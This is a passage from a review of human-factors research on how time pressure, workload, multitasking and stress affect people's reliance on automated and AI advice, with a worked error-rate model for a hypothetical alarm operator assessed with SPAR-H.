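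*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) applied time pressure only before participants received advice. The 129 participants saw two photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged whether they showed the same person. They then saw a simulated face recognition system's answer and could revise their own, with no time limit but without seeing the photographs again. Participants knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

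People changed their answer on 17.7% of trials when they saw the faces for 2 seconds, compared with 14.8% when they saw them for 10 seconds. Much of this increase, which the paper's title describes as an increase in reliance, could have occurred even if people were no more willing to give way when they disagreed with the system. Hua and colleagues point out that people who saw the faces only briefly made more initial errors and so disagreed more often with an accurate system. Their reported averages imply that initial errors rose from about 32% of trials to about 37%, a relative increase of 15%, while changed answers rose by 20%.

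Participants were also far more likely to switch when they had called their initial answer a guess than when they had been certain of it. A short look at the faces could therefore increase switching by leaving people less sure. They would not be switching to save time, since nobody had to hurry once the advice appeared.

The alarm operator has two minutes for both phases, so a shortage of time could lead them either to follow the recommendation or to keep an earlier belief that the alarm is false.

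### Why the experiments disagree

The main experiments differ in so many ways at once that no single difference accounts for their results:

| Experiment | Time limits | When advice came | Result under more pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rieger and Manzey, luggage | 4.5 or 9 seconds | Before inspection | Performance fell with and without the aid |
| Rieger and Manzey, luggage | 4.5 or 9 seconds | After inspection | Performance fell only without the aid |
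| Rieger and colleagues, luggage | 5 or 10 seconds | Before inspection | No interaction with the aid |
| Hua and colleagues, faces | 2, 5 or 10 seconds of viewing | After a first answer | More changed answers, no significant rise in accepted errors |
| Swaroop and colleagues, puzzles, second experiment | 60-second clock or none | Before a first answer | Overreliance rose from 41% to 59% |
| Shaw and Nave, puzzles | 30 seconds or none | On request | Wrong answers followed slightly less often |
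| Rosbach and colleagues, tumour cells | 10-second countdown or none | With the image | Weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 |

Rieger and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found more dependence on automation because their deadlines were much stricter. One of those studies, *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, found that hurried participants depended more on an aid for spotting targets in a simulated drone task. Strictness must matter at the extreme, since someone with no time to check can only accept the advice, reject it or guess. But strictness explains much less among the experiments in the table. Swaroop and colleagues found a large effect even though people could overrun the time limit. The limits in the puzzle experiments of Swaroop and colleagues and of Shaw and Nave both considerably worsened the performance of people working alone, which is another way to judge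 strictness, but only one of them increased overreliance.

A deadline may also be severe for some participants and not for others. *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* explains that some experiments give everyone the same limit, while others set it from each person's own untimed pace. A 5-second limit for everyone may give quick searchers plenty of time but slow ones too little. If only the slow searchers then relied more on the advice, the average increase in reliance could be very small.

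The order of advice and inspection does not explain the disagreement by itself either. Swaroop and colleagues found a significant increase in overreliance only when the advice came first, whereas in the luggage experiments the aid protected people from time pressure only when it came second. The results may differ because of what people could do with the time they saved. In Swaroop and colleagues' task, the aliens formed a queue, so accepting a recommendation left more time to treat others. Rieger and colleagues' screeners had a fixed number of bags and a separate time limit for each, so they could not use time saved on one bag to inspect another. An experiment could test this explanation by running the same task with a queue and with a time limit per case. The alarm operator's situation is closer to the queue because two other alarms are sounding.

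People also have less reason to rely on an aid that is no better than they are. Rieger and colleagues offer this as an explanation for their result, since participants did better alone than with the aid. The explanation fits the unhurried group well, but it fits the hurried group less well on sensitivity, a measure of how well someone tells bags with threats from bags without them. The aid scored 2.59, compared with 2.81 for unhurried people and 1.96 for hurried people. Relying on the aid would therefore have become worthwhile under pressure, yet there was no sign that people did so. Perhaps they did not notice how much worse they had become, because they received only a percentage score after each block.

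*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* suggests that the tendency to comply under pressure helps only when the target is hard to find, which supports a role for relative accuracy. But a very accurate aid does not guarantee more reliance. Van Rossum's (2025) master's thesis, *Under Pressure*, compared AI advice that was right 60% or 80% of the time in a visual judgment task with 74 participants. With enough time, people were biased against the poorer advice. Pressure reduced that bias but did not increase reliance on the better advice.

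The studies conflict partly because they use different measures. Changed answers, the weight of advice, the amount of search and overall accuracy can all change while the acceptance of wrong advice stays the same. Rosbach and colleagues, for example, found a higher weight of advice under the countdown but the same number of overturned correct judgments. Confidence is no substitute for these measures. In a related analysis of the pathology data, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports that average confidence barely changed under pressure, from 3.65 to 3.63 on a five-point scale, although the weight of advice rose. A loss of certainty could explain the face-matching results, but it does not obviously explain the pathology results.

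Some measures can miss reliance completely. Salatino and colleagues had 36 military cadets and officers decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks, with 4 or 15 seconds per decision and with or without AI advice. They report no significant effect of pressure or advice on the percentage of attacks. But if an AI recommends attacking in some cases and holding back in others, that percentage could stay the same even if people followed the AI much more often. Participants also almost always made the right choice in the clear-cut cases (they attacked in 95.8% of the cases that justified it and 1.8% of those that did not), so advice had little room to change their decisions. They reported feeling less responsible for their decisions under pressure and when they had advice, but this does not show that they followed the advice.

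### Null results and evidence of no effect

Several results that favour the sceptical view are null results, meaning that the difference was not statistically significant. A null result is strong evidence against an effect only if the experiment would probably have detected one large enough to matter. To argue that pressure makes no important difference, researchers would need an equivalence test, in which they first state the smallest increase in accepted errors that they would care about, such as 5 percentage points, and then check whether their data rule out an increase that large.

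Rieger and colleagues divided only 45 people between two deadlines and tested for a difference rather than equivalence. They write that their study did not provide evidence of greater dependence under pressure, which is a weaker claim than saying that pressure has no effect.

The face-matching experiment had more people but very few errors to study. The system was wrong on only two trials at each viewing time, or 258 across all participants. After people saw its wrong verdict, their accuracy fell by 44% of its initial level with 2 seconds of viewing, 45% with 5 seconds and 31% with 10. These figures tend to support the view that pressure increases the acceptance of errors, but the difference was not significant. Hua and colleagues chose a sample size that gave them an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized interaction, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. An earlier version of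 the experiment, with a large sample and an easier set of faces, also gave results that were in the predicted direction but not significant. Hua and colleagues suspect that people did too well unaided for the system to make much difference.

A null result and a significant one can also be compatible. In Swaroop and colleagues' two experiments, overreliance on advice shown first rose by 5 and 18 percentage points respectively. Ranges calculated from the p-values run from a slight decrease to an increase of about 11 points for the first experiment, and from an increase of about 5 points to one of 31 for the second, so a true increase of 5 to 11 points would fit both. The first experiment may also understate the effect, because people kept up their hurried pace in the blocks without clocks. Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments may share this problem, because the same people worked at both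 deadlines. Rieger and colleagues gave each person only one deadline, so habits carried over from another deadline cannot explain their null result.

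## Whether workload, multitasking and stress act like a shortage of time

Besides a deadline, the alarm operator has two other alarms sounding and a technician calling, which would be distracting even with an hour to deal with the possible leak. Analysts using SPAR-H or HEART score such demands separately from available time. This makes sense if the demands affect people differently from a deadline, but if they lead people to accept advice unchecked in the same way, analysts are counting the same effect more than once.

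Three versions of the example show how divided attention, overload and emotional stress differ. In the first, the operator has no deadline but must keep adjusting a valve by hand while monitoring the sensor readings. Neither task is hard, but the operator's attention is divided because checking the readings means looking away from the valve. In the second, readings, alarms and radio messages arrive faster than anyone could take them in, so the operator is overloaded and has to ignore some of them. In the third, there is one alarm and plenty of time, but a manager has threatened to dismiss the operator over the next mistake. This emotional stress takes no time and adds no task, although worry may occupy some working memory.

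Accepting a recommendation unchecked frees attention, so it would help with the valve and the overload but do little for the operator who fears dismissal. If emotional stress increases reliance, it probably does so by narrowing what people take in or by making their judgments more intuitive.

### Monitoring alone and alongside other tasks

Some of the best-known evidence on divided attention comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which reports two experiments with 40 people on a simple flight simulation. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed high, stayed low or switched between the two every ten minutes.

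After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at catching a routine's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an early version of the multitasking experiment, in which 24 people monitored four gauges with moving pointers. When a pointer shifted away from the centre, an automated routine normally turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the routine failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds from the start of the fault to notice it and press a key. Of the 16 faults in every ten minutes, the more reliable routine missed two and the less reliable one missed seven.

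Ten seconds is enough time to glance at four gauges, so a tight deadline does not explain the missed faults. More likely, people were looking elsewhere. The neglect also took time to develop, whereas a deadline applies from the first decision. The groups with constant and varying reliability did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later ten-minute block.

The instructions may explain some of the neglect. The experimenters told participants to focus on steering and fuel because the monitoring was automated, but also warned that the automation was not completely reliable and needed supervision. The instructions cannot explain all of the neglect, because the group with varying reliability received the same ones and was catching more than 80% of the failures after the fourth block.

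Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also treats attention as central to both complacency and automation bias. According to the review, both occur in experts as well as novices, and training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

The errors in the flight simulation are errors of omission, so there was no recommendation to accept. The absence of an alert from the routine implied that all was well, so *r* here is the share of periods without an alert in which the person does not check the gauges. If a routine misses 12.5% of faults and the person does not check the gauges for 60% of those, 7.5% of all faults go uncorrected, assuming that anyone who checks the gauges sees the fault.

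### Responding to alarms and trusting silence

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm. "Reliance" is trusting its silence, which frees people to attend to other tasks, and "compliance" is responding promptly when it sounds. Both are reliance in the broader sense of following automated advice. In two experiments, 32 and 24 participants, including some licensed pilots, flew a simulated uncrewed aircraft while searching for targets and monitoring the aircraft's systems. With unreliable aids, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks.

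Dixon and Wickens conclude that the two habits are relatively independent. An operator could therefore trust an algorithm completely when it raises no alarm and still ignore half of its alarms, so a single value of *r* would not describe either habit.

A companion experiment shows how workload affects each of them. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots fly similar missions while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each pilot faced ten 30-second system failures, some while following the route (low workload) and others while inspecting a target through a camera (high workload). One group had no aid, another had a perfect one, and the other two had aids that were 60% reliable. One of these gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other gave one false alarm and missed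 three failures.

| Aid | Failures detected, low workload | Failures detected, high workload | Response time, high workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92% | 11.5 seconds |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 4.8 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 100% | 42% | 23.3 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 100% | 58% | 14.8 seconds |

The imperfect aids did not harm detection when workload was low, but when it was high, pilots with an imperfect aid did much worse than pilots with no aid.

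Overreliance may explain the result for the aid prone to misses. When that aid sounded, pilots looked at the gauges within 4 seconds on average, about as quickly as those with the perfect aid, so most of the failures they missed probably occurred when it was silent. In the low-workload periods, however, they spent 18.6% of their time looking at the gauges, compared with 13.0% for pilots without an aid, so they had not simply come to trust the aid's silence. They seem to have known that they needed to check, but to have stopped when the camera work left them no capacity.

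The aid prone to false alarms had the opposite effect. It missed only one failure in ten, but pilots using it detected 42% of failures, so they must have ignored many true alarms or reacted too late. On average they took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm. After looking, they took about seven seconds longer to respond than pilots with the perfect aid, which Wickens and colleagues interpret as checking that the alarm was real. These pilots did not accept the advice unchecked, even though they were overloaded.

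Each group had only about ten pilots, so the percentages are uncertain. But the difference between the two aids suggests that workload does not consistently make people follow the advice more. It makes them leave out part of the task, which may be checking the advice or responding to the alarm.

### What workload ratings can show

Other studies measure perceived workload. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a US Army experiment in which 17 aviators handled four simulated flight tasks at once. They could hand any task over to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable, either on their own initiative or in response to a prompt that appeared when their performance fell below a threshold.

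Aviators followed prompts more often when they rated their workload higher. The average rating was 20.78 when they followed the prompt and 15.85 when they did not. Using automation improved their scores by about 1.06 points for every additional 10% of the time it was on, but did not lower their rated workload (p = 0.957). Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation after switching it on.

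The correlation does not show that workload made the aviators follow prompts. The prompts appeared only when performance was slipping, so a difficult stretch of the task could have raised the workload rating and also given the aviator a good reason to accept help. Supervising the automation could also have added to the workload. With so few aviators, the result may also partly reflect differences between them, if those who find everything demanding are also more willing to accept help.

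The experiment also varied task load directly, which could have separated these explanations, and the variation had no significant effect on the use of automation. However, the experiment compared only two sequences of easy and hard segments, with difficulties of 3-9-6-9-3 and 9-3-9-6-9. If the segments were equally long, the average difficulty was 6 in one sequence and 7.2 in the other. We can learn little about the effect of a heavy load from such a small difference.

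The automation improved the aviators' scores, so following a prompt to switch it on was usually sensible and did not amount to overreliance. To find out whether workload makes people more likely to accept wrong advice, an experiment would have to record what they do when the automation fails.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, studied 204 students in an air traffic simulation. For half the students, the automation resolved conflicts between aircraft. For the others, it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Both versions handled 24 of the 30 conflicts and failed on the other six, which the students had to find and resolve themselves. The simulation paused every three minutes for the students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10.

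Griffiths and colleagues compared each person's ratings shortly before a failure with that person's own average. In their logistic model, each point of workload above that average lowered the odds of resolving the conflict by a factor of 1.75. Someone who usually resolves 80% of the missed conflicts would therefore resolve about 70% when workload was one point above average and about 57% when it was two points above. Fatigue had a similar but smaller effect, with a factor of 1.40 per point.

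This is stronger evidence than the aviators' ratings. Each person serves as their own comparison, so a general tendency to give high ratings cannot explain the result, and the ratings came before the failures. But workload was not randomly assigned, so a busy stretch of airspace could have both raised the workload and made the conflict harder to see. Griffiths and colleagues found no effect of workload in an earlier experiment with automation that resolved conflicts itself.

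It is also unclear whether the students missed these conflicts because they relied on the automation. Some may have looked for conflicts and failed to recognize them, which would raise their own error rate, *e*, rather than *r*. The trust ratings slightly favour this explanation. Participants were 1.36 times more likely to resolve a missed conflict for each point by which their trust exceeded their own average. If workload did harm by making people rely on the automation, one might expect higher trust to do harm too. But stated trust is a poor measure of reliance. Among the Army aviators, it did not predict how much they used the automation.

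In some tasks, a low workload rating may be a sign of overreliance. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2018) tested whether high cognitive load causes automation bias when people prescribe medicines with computer support. Participants who made omission errors experienced a significantly lower load than those who did not, probably because they skipped the work of checking prescriptions. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a study by Ong and colleagues. Clinicians who used a conversational AI on difficult eye cases felt less cognitive burden and more confidence, even when their answer changed from right to wrong.

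Workload ratings therefore combine the demands of the tasks with the effort people choose to make. High demands may lead people to stop checking recommendations, which may lower their ratings. An analyst who relied on the ratings could conclude that workload was nominal, when the ratings were low because the operator was accepting every recommendation. For human reliability analysis, it is better to measure the demands themselves, such as the number of alarms and how often each needs attention.

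### The difficulty of checking

Lyell and Coiera pointed out in a 2017 review that automation bias appears in some single tasks, although many researchers have held that it occurs only when people have several. They argued that whether it appears may depend on how hard it is to verify that the automation is working correctly, and that this difficulty seems to add up across simultaneous tasks. If so, multitasking would make checking harder, and a single task that is laborious to check could produce the same bias.

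This fits the flight simulation well. Verifying the monitoring routine meant glancing at four gauges, which was easy for people with no other task but harder for those who were also steering. Verifying a drug alert is more demanding even without a second task, because the prescriber may have to look up the medicine and compare the information with the patient's record.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) confirms that automation bias can occur without multitasking. In its experiment, 120 medical students prescribed for simulated patients with correct, incorrect or no decision support. Incorrect support increased omission errors by 24.5% to 33.3%, depending on the type of scenario, and participants acted on false alerts in 51.7% to 65.8% of cases. Neither interruptions nor more complex scenarios affected these errors.

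The result for complexity fits poorly with Lyell and Coiera's argument, since one would expect complex cases to be harder to verify. But a more complicated patient history may not make a given alert harder to look up. A proper test would have to keep the case the same and change only the work needed to check the advice, for example by placing the drug reference next to the alert or several screens away.

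The result for interruptions is easier to reconcile with the flight simulation. A prescriber can return to the prescription after an interruption. In the simulation, steering continues to need attention while the gauges are being checked, so each look at them takes attention away from steering.

In a third study, from 2019, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi measured checking directly, as the proportion of time participants spent viewing the relevant information. Participants checked less when they had decision support. When the support was wrong, those who checked less made more errors. The support therefore reduced checking even without a deadline or a competing task.

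Time pressure depends on how long a check takes as well as on the deadline, so doubling the work needed for a check has the same effect as halving the time available. Showing the last hour's trend next to the alarm would ease the operator's time pressure without moving the deadline.

In SPAR-H, a difficult check therefore raises the time multiplier only when time is short. If operators skip laborious checks even when they have time for them, the analyst would have to account for this under another factor, probably ergonomics.

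### Stress without a deadline

Deadlines also cause stress, so the deadline experiments cannot isolate the effect of stress. McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, separated stress from deadlines in a study of 80 participants, 75 of them on active military duty. About half went through the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard 15-minute procedure that exposes people to uncontrollable demands and the judgment of others. The rest went through a harmless version. Anxiety scores rose only in the stressed group, which also had significantly higher cortisol, a stress hormone, afterwards.

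Participants then predicted the next number in a pattern 100 times. Each time, they chose a number, saw an AI partner's choice and gave a final answer. They alternated between two partners, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%, after being told that both were right about 90% of the time. McGuire and Bernkopf measured reliance by how often participants switched to the AI's answer when it differed from their own.

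Stressed participants reported more trust in both partners, but stress had no significant overall effect on reliance. Researchers using only a questionnaire could have inferred an effect that did not appear in participants' behaviour.

The only difference among the 63 men was in those who did not know that they were earning money for correct answers. In this group, the men under stress relied less on the better AI. This comparison involved only 31 men, so it is weak evidence against unchecked acceptance under stress. The overall null result is not strong evidence either, because COVID closures kept the experiment below its planned size.

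Participants also took less time to follow the AI's advice than to reject it. This could explain why a deadline would increase reliance when stress does not. A deadline can take away the extra time people need to reject advice, while people who are only stressed still have that time.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, compared a deadline with the fear of losing money. They had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice, which was right for half of the reviews. Everyone judged eight reviews under each of these conditions:

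- a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer
- the same bonus, with a loss of $0.80 for each wrong answer
- the same bonus, but only for correct answers given within 30 seconds

The two kinds of pressure had opposite effects on speed. When people could lose money, they spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice than when they could only earn a bonus. Under the time limit, they took about 20 seconds per review instead of about 30, which was faster than the limit required.

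To assess how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's, Haduong and Smith measured how often people who were wrong at first switched to correct advice, and how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the advice was wrong. If pressure simply made people accept more advice, the first rate would rise and the second would fall.

Under the time limit, however, both measures fell among people who saw an explanation of the advice, so they followed wrong advice more often and correct advice less often. They seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith attribute the decline to rushing and heavier reliance on the AI, and one participant reported just going along with it when the timer was running, but heavier reliance cannot explain why people switched to correct advice less often.

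The threat of losing money had smaller and less consistent effects. It made people keep their correct answers less often when they had no explanation (by 6%) or one written by a chatbot (by 8%), but not when the display highlighted the words behind the AI's prediction. Where people gave in to wrong advice more often, they also took longer, so they weren't doing it to save time. Thinking harder may not have helped much, since people working alone are right on only about 55% of these reviews, barely better than guessing.

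It is hard to say how certain these differences are. In Haduong and Smith's regression, pressure significantly reduced how often people kept a correct answer, but a single coefficient covers both the time limit and the money, so their effects cannot be separated.

Stress may still make people worse at the task itself. In a simulated surveillance mission with several drones, Wohleber and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, found that high distress was associated with poorer performance when the task was more demanding. The researchers did not manipulate distress, so poor performance may have caused some of it. Participants depended less on the automation as the mission went on, even though the work was long and tiring.

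### Which conditions resemble a deadline

Divided attention is the most like a deadline. When another task needs continuous attention, checking the automation takes time away from that task, much as checking one case takes time away from the others in a queue. People respond by checking less. The main differences are that this neglect can take about 20 minutes to develop, and that the best evidence is about people trusting that all is well when the automation gives no alert, rather than accepting its recommendations.

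Overload is less like a deadline. It makes people miss more of the automation's failures, but they may have looked without noticing them, and people who are used to false alarms may ignore true ones. Both a deadline and overload can therefore raise *e* without raising *r*. Emotional stress is the least like a deadline. It does not consistently increase reliance, and the prospect of losing money makes people slower.

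The stress factor in SPAR-H covers both fear and having too many things to do. However, the evidence suggests that competing tasks affect operators more like a shortage of time than like fear.

The choice of factor can greatly change the result. Suppose that answering the technician's radio call takes 30 seconds of the alarm operator's two minutes. If the analyst counts the call as stress, the diagnosis still has an error probability of 0.2. The analyst could instead subtract the 30 seconds from the available time and leave the call out of the stress rating to avoid counting it twice. The operator would then have 90 seconds for a check that takes at least two minutes. Because that time is inadequate, SPAR-H sets the error probability to 1.

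## Whether the effect of pressure depends on how good the advice is

An operator with 90 seconds for a two-minute check can still press the recommended button without finishing the check, so the harm from time pressure depends on how often the algorithm is wrong. If the algorithm is very good, a hurried operator who accepts every recommendation might even make fewer errors than an unhurried one who sometimes overrules it.

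### Hurried people with good and poor aids

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Stephen Rice and colleagues varied the reliability of an aid for spotting targets. Participants depended more on the aid when they were under time pressure. This extra dependence improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when reliability was low. The researchers suggest that time pressure might help when people depend too little on highly reliable automation.

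Time pressure can improve how people use a good aid only if they overrule it too often when they have plenty of time. Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, report that in an earlier experiment by Rice and Keller, people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid's recommendations and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under pressure, they tended to comply and equalled or exceeded the aid's own performance.

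Overruling a good aid lowers accuracy unless people can tell which recommendations are wrong. If an aid is right 95% of the time and someone overrules one recommendation in 20 at random, that person will be right only 90.5% of the time. Accepting a recommendation from such an aid means choosing the more likely outcome. *Time-pressure effects on performance in a base-rate task* (2004) describes a similar effect without an aid. Participants predicted which outcome would follow a cue, and in one comparison time pressure improved their performance by making them choose the more likely outcome more often.

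People can keep complying with an aid after the time pressure ends. In *Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2010) gave 72 students a 95% reliable aid for two sessions, each either rushed or unrushed. Students who were rushed in the first session did just as well in the second whether or not they were rushed again, and they kept complying even when they had time to overrule the aid. Similarly, people in Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment stayed fast after the clocks were removed. The habit of complying was useful to Rice and Keller's students because the aid was still 95% reliable.

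Tunstall and Rice's experiment suggests that following advice under pressure helps only with targets that are hard to find, although they also describe the benefit more cautiously as smaller for easy targets. Pressure also does not always shift people towards good advice. It did not in van Rossum's experiment, and stress did not in McGuire and Bernkopf's.

### Errors with right and with wrong advice

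The formula for the overall error rate, *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *e*, can account for the reversal that Rice and colleagues found. It comes from treating right and wrong advice separately. When the advice is right, accepting it unchecked causes no error, so the operator can err only by checking the case and getting it wrong:

$$\text{error rate with right advice} = (1 - r) \times e$$

When the advice is wrong, every unchecked acceptance is an error, and so is every failed check:

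$$\text{error rate with wrong advice} = r + (1 - r) \times e$$

Weighting the two by how often each kind of advice occurs gives the overall rate:

$$(1 - a)(1 - r)e + a\,[\,r + (1 - r)e\,] = r a + (1 - r) e$$

This derivation makes two strong assumptions. One is that the operator is equally likely to accept right and wrong advice without checking it. The other is that an operator who does check errs at the same rate *e* whether the advice is right or wrong.

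Suppose, purely for illustration, that pressure raises the alarm operator's *r* from 0.2 to 0.8 and *e* from 0.05 to 0.10:

| | Error rate without pressure | Error rate under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Advice is wrong | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Overall, if 1% of advice is wrong | 0.042 | 0.028 |
| Overall, if 3.3% of advice is wrong | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Overall, if 20% of advice is wrong | 0.08 | 0.18 |

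The same time pressure cuts the error rate by a third with the best of these algorithms and more than doubles it with the worst. No single time multiplier in SPAR-H or HEART could reproduce both effects.

The two conditional error rates also help separate careless checking from unchecked acceptance. If pressure only makes checks hastier, errors rise whether the advice is right or wrong. If it only makes people accept more advice unchecked, errors fall when the advice is right and rise when it is wrong. Subtracting the error rate with right advice from the rate with wrong advice gives *r*, the rate of unchecked acceptance, so researchers who report both rates can estimate *r* without observing anyone's checking.

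Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment allows a rough estimate of *r*. Without a time limit, people followed the chatbot's wrong answers 74.6% of the time and failed to follow its right answers 19.7% of the time, so *r* would be about 0.55. With a 30-second limit, the figures were 72.3% and 32.6%, which gives about 0.40. This apparent fall may not be real, because answers that ran out of time counted as wrong, and a timeout rate of one in ten would be enough to explain it.

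Salatino and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy under pressure in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment on uncrewed vehicles as a lower rate of detecting the AI's errors. Calculating *r* also requires knowing how often participants erred when the advice was right.

### The crossover point

In the table, pressure makes no difference to the overall error rate when about 3.3% of the advice is wrong. To find this point in general, let the subscript 0 stand for work without pressure and 1 for work under pressure, and set the two overall error rates equal:

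$$r_0 a + (1 - r_0) e_0 = r_1 a + (1 - r_1) e_1$$

Solving for *a* gives the crossover point:

$$a^* = \frac{(1 - r_0) e_0 - (1 - r_1) e_1}{r_1 - r_0}$$

In the example, the crossover point is (0.04 − 0.02) / 0.6, or 0.033. If pressure raises *r*, it lowers the overall error rate when *a* is below this point and raises it when *a* is above.

If pressure doesn't change the quality of checking, the crossover point is *e*, so accepting more advice helps whenever the algorithm errs less often than the operator would. In the example, that crossover point would be 5%, but hastier checks lower it to 3.3%.

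The crossover point can also be negative, which means that pressure does harm even if the advice is perfect. For example, if *r* rises only from 0.4 to 0.6 while *e* doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, the error rate with correct advice rises from 0.03 to 0.04. When *e* doubles, the share of cases that the operator checks must fall by more than half for pressure to reduce errors at all. This condition is demanding, because the largest increase in overreliance in Swaroop and colleagues' experiments was 18 percentage points, close to the 20 points assumed here. The benefit from pressure that Rice and colleagues found probably required a bigger shift towards the aid, or checks that did not get much worse.

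Pressure can also raise the error rate even when the extra unchecked acceptance limits the rise. If 5% of the advice is wrong, the operator's error rate in the original example rises from 0.05 to 0.06 under pressure. If the operator had kept accepting only 20% of the recommendations unchecked, the hastier checks would have raised it to 0.09. Once pressure has raised *e* to 0.10, accepting a recommendation is safer than checking it as long as fewer than 10% are wrong. So if *a* is between 3.3% and 10%, a supervisor would see both more errors and more unchecked acceptance, and might tell operators to check more often. That would raise the error rate further unless operators also had more time for each check.

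The formula also fits Tunstall and Rice's finding about easy and difficult targets. Suppose an aid is wrong 5% of the time and pressure again raises *r* from 0.2 to 0.8. If the targets are difficult and pressure raises *e* from 0.25 to 0.35, the overall error rate falls from 0.21 to 0.11. If they are easy and pressure raises *e* from 0.04 to 0.06, the error rate rises slightly, from 0.042 to 0.052. People who can find the targets themselves gain little from accepting the aid's answer.

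For the same reason, how reliable an aid must be depends on how well people do alone. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, cite work by Wickens and Dixon suggesting that an aid may be worse than none if its reliability is below about 70% to 75%. By the formula, an aid is worse than none whenever *a* is greater than *e*, so that threshold would fit tasks where people working alone are wrong 25% to 30% of the time. The 85% reliable aid in the luggage study by Rieger and colleagues was worse than none in this sense, because people working alone were wrong less often than the aid.

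### Fewer errors overall, but more uncaught ones

Even when pressure lowers the overall error rate, it can make the algorithm's remaining mistakes much harder to catch. Suppose that the alarm operator handles 10,000 alarms and the algorithm is wrong about 100 of them:

| | Errors when the advice is right (9,900 alarms) | Errors when the advice is wrong (100 alarms) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
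| Without pressure | 396 | 24 | 420 |
| Under pressure | 198 | 82 | 280 |

Pressure prevents 140 errors on balance. But the operator now catches only 18 of the 100 wrong recommendations, compared with 76 before.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is. An operator who wrongly overrules good advice might mostly escalate false alarms, which wastes a supervisor's time, while an algorithm's mistakes might include missing real leaks. With these numbers, pressure increases the total harm if failing to catch a wrong recommendation is more than about 3.4 times as harmful as overruling a correct one. In a nuclear plant the ratio could easily be far higher.

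Pressure also makes the operator more vulnerable to any decline in the algorithm's accuracy. In the formula, each additional percentage point of wrong advice adds *r* percentage points to the overall error rate, or 0.2 points without pressure and 0.8 with it. If a faulty sensor raised *a* from 1% to 20%, the unhurried operator's error rate would roughly double, from 4.2% to 8%, while the hurried operator's would rise more than sixfold, from 2.8% to 18%. The hurried operator might also be slow to notice the decline, because someone who rarely checks the advice will find few of its mistakes.

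The habit that Rice and colleagues found could prolong this exposure into quiet periods. If an operator checks carefully again once the pressure has gone but keeps *r* at 0.8, the error rate would be 0.018 when 1% of the advice is wrong, which is lower than either rate in the first table. When 20% is wrong, the error rate would be 0.17, almost as high as under pressure.

In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, the system's wrong verdicts misled participants, but its advice improved their overall accuracy at every viewing time, and most when they had seen the faces only briefly. Participants were still less accurate than the system alone, so on average they would have done better by accepting more of its advice.

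The experiment also gives reason to doubt that *e* is the same for right and wrong advice. The real algorithm behind the simulated system had classified every pair of faces correctly, so Hua and colleagues had to create its errors, using pairs whose similarity scores were close to the algorithm's threshold for declaring a match. If such pairs are also hard for people, *e* is highest where the advice is wrong. Suppose the unhurried alarm operator's *e* is 0.30 instead of 0.05 on the cases the algorithm gets wrong. The error rate with wrong advice then rises from 0.24, as in the first table, to 0.44, even though the operator accepts no more advice.

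### When acceptance depends on whether the advice is right

The other assumption, that people are equally likely to accept right and wrong advice unchecked, conflicts with part of Tunstall and Rice's summary. By the formula, people with an aid do worse than the aid alone only if *e* is greater than *a*, and better only if *e* is less than *a*. In the summary, unhurried people did worse than the aid and hurried people did better, so pressure would have to make checking more accurate. It seems more likely that the hurried people accepted most of the advice and mainly overruled recommendations that looked wrong at a glance. Some of the difference could also be chance.

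Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022), in *Automated decision aids*, examined how such selective acceptance could work. Their participants judged whether pairs of aircraft would come too close, either alone or with an aid that was 75% or 95% reliable. They were more accurate with the aid than alone when its advice was right, and less accurate when it was wrong. They also took longer to answer correctly when the advice was wrong than when they had no aid. The 75% aid had smaller effects on both choices and response times than the 95% aid.

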